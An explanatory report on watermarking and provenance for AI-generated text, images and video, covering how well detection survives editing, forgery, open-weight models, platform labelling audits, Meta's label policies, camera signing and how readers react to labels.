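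An illustrative calculation shows how passage length and editing affect detection. Assume that marked text scores an average of 1.2 per token, as it would if two in five tokens were choices between two equally likely candidates and the rest had no alternative. Assume also a standard deviation of 1 per token and a false positive rate of 1%. For a passage of *n* tokens, the detection threshold is about *n* + 2.33√*n*, and the probability of detecting the mark if the passage is unedited is Φ(0.2√*n* − 2.33), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

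| Illustrative passage | Average sum | Threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 240 | 233 | 69% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 480 | 447 | 95% |
| 400 tokens, 10% replaced | 447 | 447 | 51% |
| 400 tokens, 25% replaced | 419 | 447 | 8% |

Editing does so much damage because a token counts only if it and the four tokens before it all survive. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random places, the chance that all five survive is 0.9^5, or 59%. With 25% replaced, the chance falls to 24%. Replacing a single block of 100 tokens would do much less harm, and the detector would still find the mark about 74% of the time.

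### Tests of the companies' text watermarks

OpenAI has published figures for textGrain, which uses a different scheme. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. In a separate English test with 400 tokens, the mark survived word replacement better than in the illustrative example, but detection still fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and to 17% when 25% were.

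Detection also depends heavily on subject matter. OpenAI describes it as "substantially lower" for mathematics and other content where the model has little choice of words, and Anthropic reports the same weakness for factual passages. Rijo notes that translation and rewording mostly erase OpenAI's mark. The watermark therefore works best on long, loosely constrained prose that nobody has reworked. Even there, a 1% false positive rate means a university checking 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

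Outside researchers have started to examine textGrain's design. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next one, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. textGrain avoids this by keeping some randomness. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculated how much harder this randomness makes it to detect the mark in long, edited texts. In their model of a text of *n* tokens, a fraction *n*^(−*a*) of the tokens keeps the mark, and the freedom of word choice shrinks as *n*^(−*b*). As *n* grows, a detector can reliably find Aaronson's mark if 2*a* + *b* is below 1. For the basic version of textGrain, 2*a* + 2*b* must be below 1, which is stricter whenever *b* is above 0, meaning that the text becomes more predictable as *n* grows.

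Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a toy scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain but stays detectable in a case where textGrain does not. The loss therefore comes from how OpenAI constructed its method, and a better design might avoid it. These results apply to very long texts and don't predict what happens at 400 tokens. They are compatible with OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID for text, but OpenAI gave no figures for that comparison. It also released no code with its technical report, so *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, had to rebuild textGrain from the description and choose two settings that the report left open. OpenAI says it plans to release the technology as open source, which would let others check its numbers.

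The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Google's live trial of SynthID-Text covered nearly 20 million Gemini responses, but the trial measured user satisfaction, not how well the mark survives. An editorial in *Nature* said that a determined person could still remove such a mark fairly easily. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found that paraphrasing the text, mixing it with other text, and translating it into another language and back all weakened detection.

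Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes two complaints that users made after Anthropic announced the watermark, and neither is quite right. Some said it was useless because anyone could remove it, and others said nobody could escape it.

### Forgery

A forged mark can do more harm than a missing one. It can discredit a photograph or make a student's own essay look like a chatbot's. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes successful forgeries of two image watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, and a later attack that needed only one marked picture. Gaussian Shading had held up well against regeneration, so a watermark that resists removal can still be forged.

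Forging a text watermark usually takes more preparation because the attacker must first learn enough about the hidden pattern to reproduce it, as *MarkSec* (2026) explains. The paper covers two published attacks that do this and produce text that a detector can wrongly accept as marked. For SynthID-Text, the ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* shows that outsiders can find out whether a model is using the watermark, which is useful to a forger.

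People can also get a misleading mark more easily, without any attack. Claude's watermark covers translations, because Claude chooses every word of them. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in text with a valid watermark, even though the ideas and argument are the student's own. Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Google's detector has the same limitation with retouched photographs. Even a perfectly secure watermark would leave this problem, because the mark is genuine but people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

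### Models that anyone can download

Most of these tests assume that a company runs the model and adds the mark before the user sees the output. With an open-weight model, users can download the parameters and run the model themselves. Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text are part of the program that selects each token, not of the parameters, so a user can run the model with a program that leaves the watermark out. Google's release of the SynthID-Text code lets developers add the mark to such models but doesn't require them to.

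The same problem affects image generators if the watermark is added as a separate step at the end. Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion models can be downloaded, has used an older type of watermark that Gowal and colleagues consider inferior to newer ones. In the *MarkNull* tests, changing a picture's brightness or contrast was enough to make detection of a watermark of this type no better than guessing.

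Developers can instead train the mark into the model's parameters. Stable Signature adjusts part of an image generator so that its pictures come out already marked, with no separate watermarking step to skip. Abud and colleagues found that it withstood attempts to overwrite it with other watermarks. Ordinary edits damage it more. In the *MarkNull* tests, the detector recovered 99.8% of the mark's bits from untouched pictures but only about 80% after JPEG compression, and most of the deliberate attacks left it doing no better than chance. A language model trained on watermarked text can also inherit a detectable trace of the watermark.

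But anyone who has the parameters can also train the model further. Training on unmarked material does nothing to preserve the watermark, which may fade even if the user only wanted to teach the model a new style. Gowal and colleagues list protection against attackers with full access to the model as future work. Better methods wouldn't help with models that people have already downloaded without a watermark, because developers can't add one to those copies.

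## What happens on platforms, in cameras and with readers

Most people come across AI-generated pictures and videos on social media. Even if a mark survives the upload, it helps them only if the platform reads it and shows a visible label. The 2023 commitments covered companies that make AI systems and did not require platforms to do this. TikTok, Pinterest, Snapchat and X never signed them, but three signatories run platforms as well as image generators. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that have made separate promises, saying they check uploads for watermarks or signed records. They include Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

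### Marked files on social media

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested those promises. In October 2025, reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight discarded the credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, and users had to open the video's description to see it.

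One clip can't establish a failure rate, and some of the platforms had never promised to label video. Meta and Pinterest had mentioned only images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. But TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use credentials to label AI-generated video, and neither did so here.

Indicator published a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best with images, but its rate was only 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool and no others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, so difficulty coordinating with other companies can't fully explain the missing labels.

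Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

The results depended on how the content was made, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains part of the pattern. Meta AI marks its pictures with a standard metadata field. Instagram recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest picked up the signed record in OpenAI's pictures but missed the one in Google's. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but it did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to output from its meta.ai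 site.

These problems are much easier than making a watermark that a determined attacker can't remove. Nobody was attacking the files, and often one company's software didn't read a field that another company had already filled in. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. Andy Parsons of Adobe gave another explanation after the first audit, saying that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them internally without showing them to users.

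For the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly removed those signals afterwards. That figure is nearly double Indicator's first result. Some of the difference is probably progress, but not all of it can be read that way because the two audits used different tools and platforms. In January 2026, for example, a UK parliamentary briefing found that X had no specific labelling measures beyond Community Notes, which users write. By the time of the audit, X was applying AI labels automatically.

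Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, using keywords related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and had experts examine 500 of them. The deepfakes that the experts identified had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labelled only 33% of them. This figure is a better guide than the upload tests to what the public sees, and it suggests that labels are least complete on content where deception matters most. It doesn't measure how well platforms read marks, because the makers of some deepfakes may have used tools that add none, or removed the marks before posting, and the researchers also counted realistic fakes made without AI.

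The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a reason to improve how they label deepfakes. It requires them to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so, though they may choose other measures.

A label is also of little use if people can't see it. In a June 2025 audit, AI Forensics, a European research group, found that TikTok disclosures often sat in long lists of hashtags and that Instagram's labels did not appear on its website. The people posting the content had added most of the labels it found. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms now apply a larger share of labels themselves, as one would expect if machine-readable marks were starting to work.

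### Meta's labels

Meta's first automatic AI labels were too broad. In May 2024 it began putting "Made with AI" on posts when it detected industry-standard signals or when users disclosed AI use. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta supplied, says the label surprised many creators whose work had only minor AI edits. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

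The new wording was safer because it covered both creation and editing, but it was less informative because viewers could no longer tell which had happened. Meta later made the label less prominent on content only edited with AI. MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools Less* warned that this could mislead users further, because a small edit can change what a photograph appears to prove.

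In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that the company label misleading altered media instead of removing it. In *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, the Board later faulted Meta for not automatically labelling every copy of a manipulated audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians apparently discuss election rigging.

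A more damaging case occurred during the war between Israel and Iran. On 15 June 2025, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, which received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported the video, but Meta didn't review it and later said it needed no label. In March 2026 the Board overruled Meta and decided that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, which Meta reserves for content that could deceive people on important matters.

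In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board criticised Meta more broadly for labelling video only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or someone escalated the post to its policy team. Someone spreading a fake war video has no reason to disclose that it is AI-made, and escalation is rare. The Board also wanted Meta to put credentials and invisible watermarks on everything its own AI tools make.

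In its reply on 8 May, Meta declined to write separate rules for AI content and said its existing crisis procedures already covered one of the seven recommendations. It described three others, on credentials, watermarks and detection, as partly implemented. It was still assessing whether it could use high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI content. Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, called partial implementation "not good enough" in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* and noted that a few earlier recommendations had stayed under assessment for more than two years. By September the Board was describing Meta's deepfake rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*).

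Under a stricter policy that Meta introduced on 2 December 2026, anyone who posts realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Facebook or Instagram must add an "AI content" label. If Meta detects such a post without one, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the policy newly covers realistic still images, and that adding the label does not itself reduce a post's reach.

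The penalty gives creators a reason to disclose, which they mostly lacked under the old system. But it still depends on detection, and nine months earlier Instagram had recognised only one in seven of Indicator's test images. Meta says it can't label everything and that its systems will make mistakes. Hutchinson (2026) points out in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that stricter enforcement could also mean more false positives. Photographers have already faced false positives once, although Meta now exempts minimal edits and lets people request a review.

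### Photographs signed in the camera

Since no system will label every fake, some companies instead sign authentic photographs as the camera takes them. Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023, and Sony has added signing to several professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to each picture taken with their camera app. In May 2026 Canon began offering news organisations a system that signs pictures from its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras, adds a trusted timestamp and lets editors check a picture's history (Canon, 2026). Canon launched it first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

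Platforms may begin to show this information too. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) reports that Instagram will introduce a camera-capture label, first for photos taken in its own app and later for photos from other apps.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a firmware update that made the Z6III its first camera with C2PA signing. Eight days later it confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode can combine a new shot with an existing picture, and the camera signed the result even when the existing picture came from somewhere else.

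PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then generated a picture of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format with the help of a second camera that couldn't sign anything, and used the multiple-exposure mode to get a signature. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated picture, and it passed validation.

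The cryptography had worked as designed, but the pug had never been in front of the lens.

Nikon suspended its service, which stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could presumably go on signing pictures. Nikon therefore announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation helps only if the software that checks a picture also checks that the certificate is still valid, and Nikon doesn't control that software. Revocation can also penalise honest photographers whose pictures were signed with those certificates.

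A manufacturer can repair a fault like this one, but it is harder to stop someone from pointing a properly working camera at a screen that shows a fake. The signature would then be accurate but misleading. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the problems go beyond any one product because the C2PA specifications themselves fall short.

### How readers respond

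Very few people look into AI labels when they see them. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed the "AI info" label more than 380 billion times, and users clicked it or took some other action about 26 million times. That is roughly once in every 15,000 displays, and the rate on Instagram was about one in 17,000. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on the screen, and people can notice a label without clicking it, so these figures don't measure how many people read it. They do suggest that very few people see any explanation behind the label.

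*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Many participants assumed that an AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

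A general AI label therefore casts some doubt on everything it is attached to, and does little to help readers separate true claims from false ones. This can hurt a charity that illustrates a true story with an AI-generated picture. However, the experiments used headlines. A label on a realistic video of an event is more relevant, because viewers learn from it that the footage is not a recording of the event. The Washington Post reported that Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who study labels on AI content, found that people do learn from labels that such content is fake.

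Feng and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to Content Credentials in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with information about where the pictures came from and how they had been edited. The information often made people more doubtful of deceptive pictures, especially if it revealed that a picture combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures, because they took a problem with the record as a sign that the picture was false.

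If a site damages the provenance record of a genuine photograph during upload and then shows a warning about it, the photographer may therefore be worse off than if the photograph had no record.

Unlabelled content may gain credibility when other posts carry labels. The best-known evidence comes from warnings about false news, which are stronger than AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed headlines to 5,271 people and attached warnings to some of the false ones. People who saw these warnings rated the remaining headlines as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. In a second experiment with 1,568 people, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because participants could then see that a missing mark meant nobody had checked the headline.

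If AI labels work in the same way, a platform that labels 61% of marked content could make the remaining 39% slightly more convincing. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues report more belief in misleading AI content that lacks a label. The second experiment is also an argument for camera credentials, because marking some authentic photographs in a feed might make people less likely to trust anything without a label.

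The same review reports that users say they want labels on all AI content, but many are confused about what the labels mean. It also reports that engagement can fall when a post is labelled, which gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. Meta's assurance that it won't reduce the reach of labelled posts doesn't remove this incentive, since viewers may lose interest on their own.

### The dispute over credentials

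Supporters of Content Credentials attribute the failures on platforms mainly to slow adoption. C2PA aims for voluntary, worldwide use across many kinds of software and devices. Credentials become more useful as more cameras add them, more editing programs preserve them and more platforms display them. Parsons said in October 2025 that Adobe expected more platforms to display credentials in the coming months, and the March audit partly confirmed this.

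On this view, credentials don't have to catch every fake to be worth having. A newspaper can check a signed picture from its own photographer regardless of what propagandists do elsewhere. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against someone removing the whole record.

*AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* (2024), from the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that people who want to deceive will remove watermarks or use tools that don't add them. The same objection applies equally to signed records. In October 2025 such people didn't need an obscure tool, because the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark. The coalition replies that credentials are for people who want to show where their work came from. That is reasonable but, like the case for breakable watermarks,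 it offers little against deliberate deception.

Other critics blame the companies rather than the technology. Nabiha Syed, executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, said the platforms "should have been prepared" for the flood of AI video, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, told Indicator that companies with real technical obstacles should describe them so that others can help, and should not "use complexity as a shield for inaction". Google told The Washington Post that adoption "will take time". That explanation is more persuasive for a platform that has to read other companies' files than for YouTube, which failed to label videos from Google's own generator.

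WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human rights abuses, warned in its report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) that tools for proving authenticity could expose their users to surveillance and lead others to dismiss footage from people who don't have them. Someone filming police violence may be using an old phone, or may have good reason to remove every detail that could identify them.

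C2PA replies that its system is opt-in and that it has taken privacy and human rights into account. Its core specification also no longer defines how a record should express a person's identity. This keeps names out of the core specification, but the security of any identity information now depends on which separate specification the creator chose. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines this change.

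The opt-in principle protects people only while unsigned pictures are normal. If Instagram's camera label becomes common, or newsrooms start to prefer signed footage, fewer people may believe a video from a witness who left the provenance record off for safety.
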